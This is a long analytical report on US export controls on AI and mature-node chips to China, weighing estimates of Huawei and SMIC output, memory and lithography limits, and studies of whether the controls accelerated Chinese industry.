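Earlier forecasts were often wrong, which is a good reason to distrust any single estimate. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Epoch now puts Huawei's output alone at 800,000. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei seems likely to exceed a million by about half, mainly by using the slower memory. But even if Huawei's true output is twice Epoch's figure, it still produces less than a tenth as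 much computing power as Nvidia.

The memory limit will probably loosen. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips will have improved by then, so with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

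### Fifteen designers and one foundry

Some analysts see SMIC as a tighter limit than memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the foundry's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. In the low case above, SMIC would be the tighter limit even for Huawei, because it could make only 0.9 million Ascend 950s, while Epoch expects Huawei to sell about 1.07 million. In the other two cases, memory runs out first. The 950PR also makes SMIC's capacity matter more, because the chip needs two logic dies but no HBM.

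Smaller designers have a harder time getting wafers. TMTPost estimates that China will need 4.2 million AI chips in 2026 and that SMIC could supply 2.6 million. It says Huawei gets priority, while Cambricon, the next largest designer, gets about a tenth of the 7 nm line. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but SMIC's own results also suggest a shortage. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that supplies for AI would stay tight through 2027 and that some equipment now took more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Huawei has also admitted that its supply falls short of demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls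 Ascend roadmap forward again*).

The November 2026 rule on remote access may lengthen the queue, because it also tightened the checks on foreign foundries. Until then, TSMC or Samsung could clear a Chinese design by certifying that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, explains that BIS has closed this route to Chinese designers. New chips at 16 nm and below now need either an advance classification from BIS or a case-by-case review, even if they are for phones or cars. The article also mentions unconfirmed reports that TSMC has suspended affected orders.

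On the day the rule took effect, shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% and those of its competitor MetaX fell almost 15%. Investors apparently thought that Chinese chip designers still depended on foreign factories. If production of phone and car chips now moves to SMIC, it will compete with production of AI accelerators for wafers and tools. Patel and colleagues had noted in 2025 that SMIC had more room for AI chips because Chinese phone makers could use TSMC. Restricting ordinary phone chips could therefore reduce China's AI chip output, which is an argument for broader controls even for someone who cares only about frontier AI.

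### A larger share of a smaller market

CSIS cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese chips will make up 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Other analysts forecast a much larger share, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales as Nvidia retreated.

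Such shares can rise because domestic sales grow or because imports fall, though critics of the controls often cite them as evidence of failure. Suppose Chinese companies make 1 million H100-equivalents a year and China imports 3 million, so the domestic share is 25%. If the US or Chinese government then cuts imports to 1 million, the share doubles to 50% even though Chinese companies make no more chips than before, and developers get half as much new computing power each year.

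Actual Chinese output has grown, so the rising share reflects both causes. It still helps Huawei, which gains customers and revenue, and hurts Nvidia. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, a 50% share is a clear loss, but it is very weak evidence of whether the controls have denied China computing power.

Chips counted as "domestic" can also contain foreign parts. A teardown that Epoch cites found that Huawei's 910C, the leading Chinese accelerator of 2025, had logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in breach of the controls. Sales of the 910C in 2025 therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make at the time.

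### Imports, rented computing and smuggling

Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, which implies that Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Other sources of computing power are harder to count.

| Source in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese designers | about 1.1 million | An estimate, including foreign HBM |
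| H200s sold under licence | about 0.1 million | Calculated from Nvidia's revenue |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | up to 0.6 million | Two unnamed people; may overlap with the row above |
| Nvidia graphics cards on order | up to 0.9 million | A reported order, perhaps undelivered |
| Computing rented abroad | unknown | Operators rarely name their customers |
| Smuggled accelerators | unknown | Epoch counts smuggled HBM only |

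The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and its sales in the previous quarter were smaller. If each of the three million graphics cards is just under the limit for consumer hardware, a TPP of 4,800, it has 30% of an H100's speed, and together the cards would match Huawei's output for the year. They are poorly suited to training large models because they lack HBM and fast links, but they could take over much of the inference work and free better chips for training.

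If all the reported H200s and graphics cards arrived, China would gain about 2.6 million H100-equivalents from the sources of computing power that have been quantified, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Actual deliveries are probably much lower. Beijing's import limits alone may be keeping out more computing power than smuggled HBM provides. Epoch estimates that the smuggled HBM is enough for 80,000 chips in 2026, but describes this estimate as highly speculative.

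Smuggled accelerators could add substantially to the total. At the end of November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. So the US government was apparently still trying to establish whether they had.

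### The EUV prototype

In the longer run, China's supply of AI chips depends on whether its factories can move beyond 7 nm and 5 nm at a reasonable cost. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Without EUV lithography, SMIC has to rely on multiple patterning for any further gain.

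According to CSIS, Chinese scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers, who used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If the report is accurate, China built the machine much earlier than many outsiders expected.

To become a production tool, a prototype needs a powerful and steady light source, nearly perfect mirrors and precise alignment, and it has to run day and night without constant repairs. ASML delivered its first EUV test machines in 2006, but TSMC didn't use EUV in mass production until 2019. Chinese engineers may go faster because they know that the design works and can study existing parts, but parts from old machines cannot equip a whole industry. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese advanced lithography will matter before 2030 and expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nm until then.

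Huawei also plans to fit more transistors in the same area by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It intends to start with phone chips in 2026 and extend the method to Ascend chips in 2030. China can still import most of the tools for bonding the layers, but defects are again a problem, especially for large chips. At the yields in Epoch's example, half of the two-layer stacks made from small phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies.

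### Models months behind, chips years behind

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models are months behind the best American models on the market, while Huawei's accelerators are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

The gap between models is smaller than the difference in computing power alone would suggest, so other factors must be narrowing it. McGuire notes that the computing power used to train a frontier model has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the computing power would be a little over two years behind (4.2 to the power of 2.2 is about 25).

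A training run uses only a fraction of a country's chips. At the end of 2025, the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. On paper, that is less than a third of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026, although half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which are unsuited to training. A shortage does more harm to other work, such as trying out ideas and serving users. Chinese companies have also trained important models on American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced link speed that Washington allowed China to buy until October 2023.

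Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. An earlier Epoch piece, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, and described the Chinese software as buggy and poorly documented. American developers also complain about a lack of chips, so complaints alone don't prove that the controls are the cause. The failed training run is stronger evidence because it led DeepSeek to choose Nvidia's chips over Huawei's.

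Efficient training has also reduced the effect of the shortage. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls towards compression, cheaper fine-tuning and faster inference. They also counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American project.

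The study shows an association, which may have causes other than the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon after the October 2022 rule, and interest in language models would have surged anyway. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software for years before the controls. These trends are less able to explain the contrast between the two countries around particular announcements, but other events in the same weeks could have contributed to it.

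When Alibaba or DeepSeek publishes a model's parameters, other Chinese companies can adapt the model instead of using scarce chips to train their own. But American companies can download the same models and read the same papers. If a new method halves the computing power needed for training, a developer with 25 times as many chips can use it too and still has 25 times as much computing power. More efficient training narrows the gap between Chinese and American models only if the Chinese developer keeps the method secret, or if extra computing power no longer improves the models much.

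Chinese developers may also have learned from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tao cites a CNBC report that new limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap through 2027. In the same article, the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says the gap "could persist for quite some time", but argues that China can match or beat the United States in making AI cheap and widely available. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, so the chip shortage has not kept it from ordinary users.

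### Two readings of the same evidence

McGuire argues that the controls are working and cites Huawei's weakness as proof. Epoch also attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, through their effects on memory, lithography and access to TSMC. The best evidence for this view is that Huawei is constrained in the areas the controls cover. Patel and colleagues add that Beijing asked Washington to relax the rules on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the 2025 trade talks. They estimate that with enough memory, China's advanced factories could have produced more than 5 million of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026.

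CSIS accepts that the controls slowed large AI projects in the short run. By contrast, though, it expects the advantage to be brief, because the controls united Chinese chip buyers, suppliers and officials behind self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is also sceptical of the belief in Washington that the United States can lock in its lead. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a projection that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced nodes by 2035. This is compatible with either view, since it would be great progress but would come thirteen years after the first rule.

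For 2026, the evidence on chips favours McGuire and Epoch. Critics have a better case on models, because a lead of months is small given such a large difference in hardware. That lead could still matter a lot if AI progress is fast. The hardware gap may also affect models more as companies use computing power for large teams of AI agents and automated research.

### What China would have bought otherwise

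Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so any estimate of how much computing power the controls denied China is rough. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. But American cloud companies now spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones do. If Nvidia's chips were divided between the two countries in proportion to that spending, China would get an eighth, or about 2.9 million.

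Both figures are well above the roughly 1.2 million that Chinese designers and licensed H200 sales provide. The first assumes that Chinese spending would have kept pace with an extraordinary boom in American spending. The second is probably too low, because Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips. Neither accounts for the possibility that the Chinese government would have limited Nvidia's sales at some point even without American controls.

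Nvidia's output is also limited. McGuire notes that the company can barely meet American demand, so selling China several million chips would have left fewer for American customers. The controls may therefore have widened the American lead both by reducing China's supply and by leaving more chips for American customers. How much they widened it depends on whether Nvidia and its suppliers would have built more capacity to serve the Chinese market.

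## Testing whether the controls made China's mature-chip industry grow

China's output of mature chips was already growing quickly before the October 2022 rule, so the dates when Chinese companies planned, paid for and opened their factories matter as much as total output.

### A third, two fifths or half of the world's capacity

China's larger industrial companies made 484.28 billion chips in 2025, up from 108.72 billion in 2015, an average growth rate of 16% a year (Wang 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). The figure counts units, so a power chip worth a few cents counts as much as an AI accelerator. It includes memory and advanced chips, but simple chips make up most of the total.

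Estimates of China's share of world capacity range from under a third to a half, largely because they count different things.

| Source | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, March 2023 | 27% | Capacity at 20 to 45 nm |
| Rhodium Group, March 2023 | about 30% | Capacity at 50 to 180 nm |
| Rhodium Group, end of 2023 | 31% (17% in 2015) | World production of legacy chips, 28 nm and older |
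| TrendForce, projection for 2027 | 39% | World capacity for legacy chips |
| Rhodium Group, projection for the early 2030s | 46% | Capacity at 50 to 180 nm, foundries only |
| CSIS, 2026 | about half | Capacity for "mature node and commodity devices", with no node given |

The 31% and 39% figures both come from Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a 2024 report on Chinese legacy chips. The 31% is a share of production and the 39% is a share of capacity, but the two measures should be close if Chinese factories use about as much of their capacity as factories elsewhere.

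CSIS's figure of 50% is hard to reconcile with the same series. Rhodium Group counted plans to add capacity for about 4 million wafers a month in China and 3.3 million in the rest of the world, measured in 200 mm wafers, so China would build 55% of the new capacity. With that share of the additions, China could go from 31% of the total to 50% only if world capacity grew almost fivefold. CSIS is probably counting something narrower, such as foundries alone, which would leave out companies like Texas Instruments.

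Measures of China's chip production also depend on whether they include foreign-owned factories. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Chinese companies met only 12% of China's demand for chips in 2023, or 23% including the Chinese factories of foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung.

### Full factories in 2026

SMIC's revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 33.9% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company used 97.3% of its capacity of 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0% to 29.9%. Profit for shareholders more than doubled to $428 million.

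High utilisation matters because a foundry pays for its machines whether or not it uses them. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of SMIC's production costs. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $184 million while those costs fell slightly.

SMIC's profits are a poor measure of its mature-chip business because it does not report mature and advanced chips separately. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC can make 45,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month. That would be about a tenth of its total capacity by area, but each advanced wafer sells for several times as much as a mature one.

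Hua Hong is a better test because nearly all its chips are mature. It reported third-quarter revenue of $987 million, up 19.9%, and a profit of $123 million, up 147%. It had just bought Huali, a sister company, and included it in the figures for both years, restating the earlier one. Without Huali, Hua Hong's gross margin was 19.9%. Its chairman, Bai Peng, said supply was getting tight for some products even as the company added capacity, and credited demand from AI, which extends to mature chips.

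That demand has helped foundries everywhere. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Second-tier foundries' repair rally lifts margins back to 30%*, describe a recovery across the world's mature foundries as AI orders spread to older nodes. SMIC's margin is also close to 30%. Because a Taiwanese foundry that no American rule protects from competition is benefiting from the same boom, high profits in 2026 are weak evidence that the controls helped Chinese firms. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, concludes only that results for the first half of the year show Chinese foundries can fill their factories, raise prices and make money at mature nodes, largely by selling to Chinese customers.

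### The CSIS argument

In a 2026 CSIS study, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make the most careful version of the argument that the controls backfired. They begin with the failure of China's earlier chip policy. Since 2014 the Chinese government has put an estimated $150 billion into chips, aiming to meet 70% of domestic demand from domestic production by the end of 2025. It reached about 30%. China built factories, but Chinese buyers were reluctant to buy from them.

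In their view, the controls solved this demand problem by making foreign supplies seem unsafe to rely on. Customers began to plan their products around what Chinese suppliers could make, which gave those suppliers orders to build for. They see this coordination as more important than the extra push the controls gave to state policy.

They find the change easiest to see in mature chips. Chinese capacity there grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. Buyers reportedly turned to domestic chips to hedge against further controls, because the government pressed them to, and because the chips had improved. Beijing and the provinces also stepped up their efforts. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

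Shivakumar and his colleagues accept that American officials must have expected some reaction, but doubt that they foresaw its speed. They suggest that the growth of mature production "may have been an unforeseen consequence", and conclude that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

The account of demand is persuasive, but the growth figure does little to support it. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* gives almost the same figure, growth four times as fast as demand, for 2015 to 2023, and most of that period came before the October 2022 rule. Of the three reasons the authors give for buyers' behaviour, only the hedge against future controls follows directly from American policy. They also acknowledge that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the shift.

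The missed 70% target can support either side. It shows that state money alone had not won over buyers, as the authors argue. But the 30% figure is for 2025, after three years of controls, so fear of being cut off had not brought China close to 70% either.

### Money and engineers from blocked projects

The most familiar explanation is that the controls diverted chipmakers from advanced chips to mature ones. Fortune (2024) reported that chipmakers cut off from advanced tools were "turning to the less advanced chips they can still produce". Sinification's *Why China is winning the chip war* presents the Chinese version of this argument, adding that mature chips account for more than 70% of world chip consumption and that large-scale production can lead to better technology, as it did in Japan in the 1980s.

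The pattern of new factories partly fits this explanation. Rhodium Group found that Chinese capacity was growing fastest at 20 to 40 nm, just above the American limit, where a company with idle engineers and money for an advanced fab would most naturally build. But companies also have good commercial reasons to build there, because the 28 nm node is cheap and good enough for many products, including the car microcontrollers that China mostly imports.

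SMIC's plans are evidence against blaming the October 2022 rule for the growth of China's mature-chip industry. Between July 2020 and August 2022, SMIC announced four large factories for chips at 28 nm and older, in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin. Together they were to cost about $26 billion and process 340,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, or 765,000 in 200 mm equivalents. That is nearly a fifth of the planned Chinese capacity additions that Rhodium Group later counted. Earlier American measures may have contributed, because SMIC announced the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin factories after BIS added it to the Entity List in December 2020. It had agreed on the Beijing factory before the listing, but by then it already knew that it could not get an EUV machine.

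There is also little sign that blocking advanced projects freed much money for mature chips. Rhodium Group's earlier study reported that when the October 2022 rule hit YMTC, the flash-memory maker, state-backed investors gave it a further $7 billion. SMIC kept expanding its 7 nm lines. Beijing seems to have increased spending on both the blocked projects and mature ones. Nobody appears to have published a count of engineers who moved from advanced to mature production, so the part of the explanation about engineers remains a guess.

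Chim Lee, an economist quoted in Fortune, gives a different reason for building mature-chip factories: "They have to start somewhere." A latecomer would start with easier chips even if no one had blocked the harder ones. American Affairs, a policy journal, also expected Chinese firms to keep expanding at mature nodes, because most domestic demand is for those chips.

### Tools bought early

A chipmaker that fears a future ban has a reason to buy machines before it needs them. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, studies this with a comparison group. It uses monthly exports from seven chip-producing economies between January 2017 and August 2024. The data cover 32 trade categories, including 17 for chipmaking tools, and the American rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted five of those 17.

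The simplest approach would be to check whether exports of restricted tools to China rose after the rules. But they might have risen everywhere, or China might have been buying more chip-related goods of every kind. The authors therefore used a method called triple difference, which makes both comparisons at once:

effect = (growth in restricted goods to China ÷ growth in restricted goods to other countries) ÷ (growth in other goods to China ÷ growth in other goods to other countries)

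Suppose European exports of restricted tools to China double and those to other countries rise by 20%, while exports of other chip-related goods grow at the same rate to all destinations. The first bracket is 2.0 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, and the second is 1. The estimated effect of the controls would then be a 67% increase.

After the American rules, exports of restricted tools to China from economies other than the United States were 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year, higher than expected from the comparison. Exports from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%. American exports of the same tools did not change significantly, while American chip exports to China fell by about a fifth. The increase in tool exports became clear about eight months after a rule took effect, and it lasted.

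This is the best evidence that the controls changed what Chinese factories did, but it has important limits. Trade categories do not distinguish a tool for a 28 nm line from one for memory or 7 nm chips. A second statistical method gave an increase of only 23%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the controls from a rise in demand that affected only China and mainly the restricted kinds of tool. A wave of planned factories opening in 2023 would cause such a rise. ASML, for example, said in 2023 that most of its Chinese deliveries that year filled orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could meet because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs.

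Bonnet and colleagues also looked at Chinese chip production, without a comparison group. In the TechInsights data they used, China's share of world output rises by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. They link the rise to the opening of factories that Beijing had supported for years, and do not attribute it to the controls.

The extra tools could have raised China's share of the world's mature-chip capacity by almost 2 percentage points, according to a rough estimate based on the cost of SMIC's Shanghai project. That project costs $8.87 billion for a capacity of 100,000 300 mm wafers a month. If tools account for three quarters of the cost, $11.45 billion of extra tools would add capacity for about 170,000 such wafers a month, or 390,000 in 200 mm equivalents. Rhodium Group's figures imply that the world's mature capacity was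 roughly 14 million wafers a month at the end of 2023.

That is close to an upper limit for one year of extra purchases, because it assumes that every tool went to a mature factory and none replaced an American one. Some buyers also bought tools earlier than they otherwise would have. China's share of ASML's sales fell after 2024, as one would expect after early buying. In that case the controls made factories open sooner, and the effect on capacity by 2030 may be small.

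### Chinese chips as insurance

Buyers' fear of losing foreign chips is central to the CSIS argument, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Rhodium Group describes Chinese makers of phones, cars, computers and medical devices as increasingly worried about disruption from American controls. In 2022 SMIC earned about 74% of its revenue in China. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 90.8%, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

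Some of that increase, however, comes from American customers moving orders out of China because of tariffs and upcoming limits on government purchases. This raises the Chinese share of SMIC's sales even if no Chinese company changes supplier.

The shift to domestic chips also began well before 2022. Chinese research firms estimate that domestic companies raised their share of China's power-chip market from about 6% in 2015 to 23% in 2021, or nearly 3 percentage points a year. Their share of the analogue-chip market rose from about 6% in 2016 to 14% in 2022. Most of these gains came too early for the October 2022 rule to have caused them, though fear of export controls may have contributed after the US added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019.

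The insurance explanation fits poorly with prices in late 2023, a year after the rule that was supposed to have created the demand. According to Rhodium Group, SMIC, Hua Hong and a newer foundry, Nexchip, were offering lower prices to win customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, which reportedly responded with cuts of 10 to 30%. If worried buyers had been seeking out Chinese wafers, the Chinese foundries would have had little need to undercut their rivals. It looks more as if the foundries added capacity first and then had to find customers for it.

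More recent figures fit CSIS's argument better. If its estimate of 30% self-sufficiency in 2025 measures the same thing as TechInsights' 23% for 2023, the rate rose by 7 percentage points in two years, which is a fast increase. The comparison is shaky because the estimates come from different sources.

Insurance buying can also last after the fear has gone. A company that has redesigned its circuit board for a Chinese microcontroller and rewritten the software has little reason to change back. The controls could therefore affect customers more in the long run than one would expect from the production figures up to 2023.

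### Urgency and state money

China's chip policy was already urgent before the controls, so it is difficult to tell how much urgency they added. The national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, began in 2014 with about $20 billion. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan with the 70% target, followed a year later. A second phase of the fund started in 2019 with about $28 billion.

The third phase began in May 2024, after two rounds of broad American controls. It had 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, roughly as much as the first two phases together. A critic can reasonably argue that the controls made the sum larger. The timing is weaker evidence, since the government had started a new phase every five years. Much of the money may also go to tools, memory and AI chips instead of mature-chip factories.

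Chinese foundries' spending also changed before 2022. Rhodium Group compared foundries' ratios of capital spending to sales. A high ratio means that a company is building for customers it does not yet have. From 2015 to 2022 the Chinese ratio was far above that of foreign competitors, and the gap widened sharply in 2020. Cheap state finance explains how Chinese companies could sustain this spending. American pressure may help explain the timing, because the gap widened after the US added Huawei to its Entity List and around the time it added SMIC, but the worldwide chip shortage also began in 2020.

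Tom's Hardware offered the simplest version of the argument that the controls backfired, but even it described heavy state backing as the main cause of the increase in production. It also noted that output in early 2024 was almost three times that of early 2019, so the increase continued a rise that had begun several years earlier.

### The shortage, electric cars and closures abroad

Between 2020 and 2022, many buyers tried Chinese chips because they could not get any others. STMicroelectronics, a large European chipmaker, was quoting delivery times of a year or more for most of its popular STM32 microcontrollers. The Chinese company GigaDevice sold versions that often fitted the same sockets, and Rhodium Group showed that its microcontroller revenue tripled from $122 million in 2020 to $363 million in 2021. This growth came before the October 2022 rule, so the rule did not cause it. Buyers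 everywhere also learned from the shortage to keep a second supplier, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they did so to guard against shortages or sanctions.

Electric cars added a large new market for chips. Carmakers in China sold about 1.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2020 and 9.5 million in 2023. If each contains $670 more in chips than a conventional car, the extra 8.1 million cars added about $5.4 billion a year in chip demand, not far below SMIC's total revenue in 2023. Domestic brands have more than 80% of China's electric-car market, and they are more willing than foreign brands to buy Chinese chips.

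But Chinese suppliers provided only about 10% of the chips for cars in China in 2023, according to a Nikkei report cited by Rhodium Group, so most of the new demand at first went to foreign companies. Electric cars therefore explain Chinese firms' many planned factories better than their chip sales through 2023. Those sales may be rising now. Industrial and automotive customers accounted for 19.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.9% a year earlier, and sales to them more than doubled.

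Foreign closures can raise China's share of capacity without any Chinese investment. If China has 31 of every 100 units of capacity and foreign companies close 5, its share rises to 32.6%. TSMC announced in 2025 that it would stop using 150 mm wafers within two years and consolidate its 200 mm production, and Samsung has reportedly cut its 200 mm capacity too. Both have better uses for their space and engineers during the AI boom. These closures help explain the tight supply and good prices of 2026, but they came too late to explain the growth up to 2023.

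### The trend test

One simple test is to compare growth before and after the controls. China's share of mature chips rose from 17% in 2015 to 31% in 2023, or 1.75 percentage points a year. TrendForce projects that it will reach 39% in 2027, which is a rise of 2 points a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would reach 38% in 2027, one point below the projection.

This suggests that the controls changed little, but the test is weak. It compares two trends using only three data points, one of which is a forecast from 2024, and it mixes production with capacity. The 31% already includes the first fourteen months of the broad controls and several years of measures against Huawei and SMIC. A steady trend can also hide two changes that cancel out. If Chinese growth would have slowed during the 2023 price war without the controls, then the controls kept it at its old pace.

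The answer also depends on how growth is measured. In relative terms, the same figures show a slowdown, since China's share grew by 7.8% a year up to 2023 and should grow by only 5.9% a year after that. Official statistics put output at 359.4 billion chips in 2021, and it fell by 9.8% to about 324 billion in 2022.

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mature chips, in percentage points | 1.75 (2015 to 2023) | 2.0 (2023 to 2027, projected) |
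| Share of mature chips, in relative terms | 7.8% (2015 to 2023) | 5.9% (2023 to 2027, projected) |
| Number of chips made, dividing at the 2021 peak | 22% (2015 to 2021) | 8% (2021 to 2025) |
| Number of chips made, dividing at the 2022 low | 17% (2015 to 2022) | 14% (2022 to 2025) |

Only one of the four measures shows any acceleration. The other three make it hard to argue that a large surge began in October 2022, but they don't prove that the controls held China back, because growth naturally slows as an industry gets bigger. CSIS describes the 9.8% fall as following the controls, but the rule came in October, after most of that year's production.

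Companies had already planned a large part of the later growth before the October rule. Rhodium Group listed the factories announced by March 2023, most of which were planned before the rule. At 50 to 180 nm, those plans alone would have raised China's share of world capacity from about 30% to 35% within five years and added 900,000 wafers a month, compared with 1.1 million in the rest of the world.

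### What happened to companies under sanctions

Two other studies compare Chinese companies affected by American controls with similar companies that were not. Both test assumptions behind the backfire argument, though neither measures mature-chip capacity.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the 2012 to 2024 accounts of 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They compared each group of newly listed companies with similar ones that BIS had not listed, and checked that the two had followed parallel trends before the listing. After listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than expected from the comparison, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. The losses grew over five years, and companies in electronics and computing felt them sooner.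 Measures of solvency did not change significantly, so most of the companies survived.

This counts against the idea that sanctions make their targets stronger. SMIC seems to be an exception, since it has grown greatly since its listing. But a listed company can shrink while its industry grows, if its customers go to an unlisted Chinese competitor. If that competitor is in the comparison group, the shift also exaggerates the measured loss. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed companies moved business to new firms under other names. The sample covers many industries besides chips and includes only companies that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing. About one in eight of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data.

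Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They studied a 2007 American rule that restricted goods with possible military uses. BIS first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then removed 18 after a review. This let them compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with an unusually good comparison group, companies that had imported only the goods BIS removed.

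Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90% relative to their earlier average, and imports from other countries did not make up the loss. The affected importers then spent 49% more on research and filed 41% more patent applications than expected from the comparison. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their applications for patents related to the restricted goods. CSIS describes a similar process, in which buyers lose access to foreign goods and domestic suppliers develop replacements.

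These findings are only indirect evidence about 28 nm factories. Liu and colleagues measured research and patents, not production, and the 2007 rule cut off the goods, whereas Chinese companies can still buy most mature chips and tools from abroad. The increase was concentrated in companies that the state does not own, but state-owned enterprises account for most of the five big toolmakers' sales to China. Patents are also an uncertain measure of progress. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies that found listed companies filed more patents, but other research has found fewer patents after a listing, or more patents of lower quality.

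### How much of the growth each side can claim

Between 2015 and 2023, China's share of mature chips rose by 14 percentage points, and almost none of that rise can be due to the October 2022 rule. A large chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so nearly all the factories producing in 2023 were under way before the rule. State funds, the chip shortage and expected demand from cars explain the rise much better.

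The disagreement is over how much the controls contributed to the 8 points of growth that TrendForce projected for 2023 to 2027. Continuing the old trend would account for 7 of them, leaving 1 for the controls. The calculation from tool imports attributes almost 2 to the controls, assuming that every extra machine went to a mature-chip factory and none would have arrived later anyway. By these estimates, the controls caused between an eighth and a quarter of the growth since 2023, and less than a tenth of the growth since 2015. The true effect could be zero, because some measures show no acceleration. It could also be more than a quarter of the growth since 2023 if Chinese investment would otherwise have fallen after the price war.

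Critics have a stronger case if they include the measures against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC between 2018 and 2020. Those came before the jump in foundry spending and most of SMIC's new 28 nm projects, although it is impossible to separate their effect from that of the shortage. But they restricted named companies, and Washington imposed them before frontier AI was a main concern. If they caused much of the growth, they did so by raising fears of being cut off, and a focus on AI chips had little to do with it.

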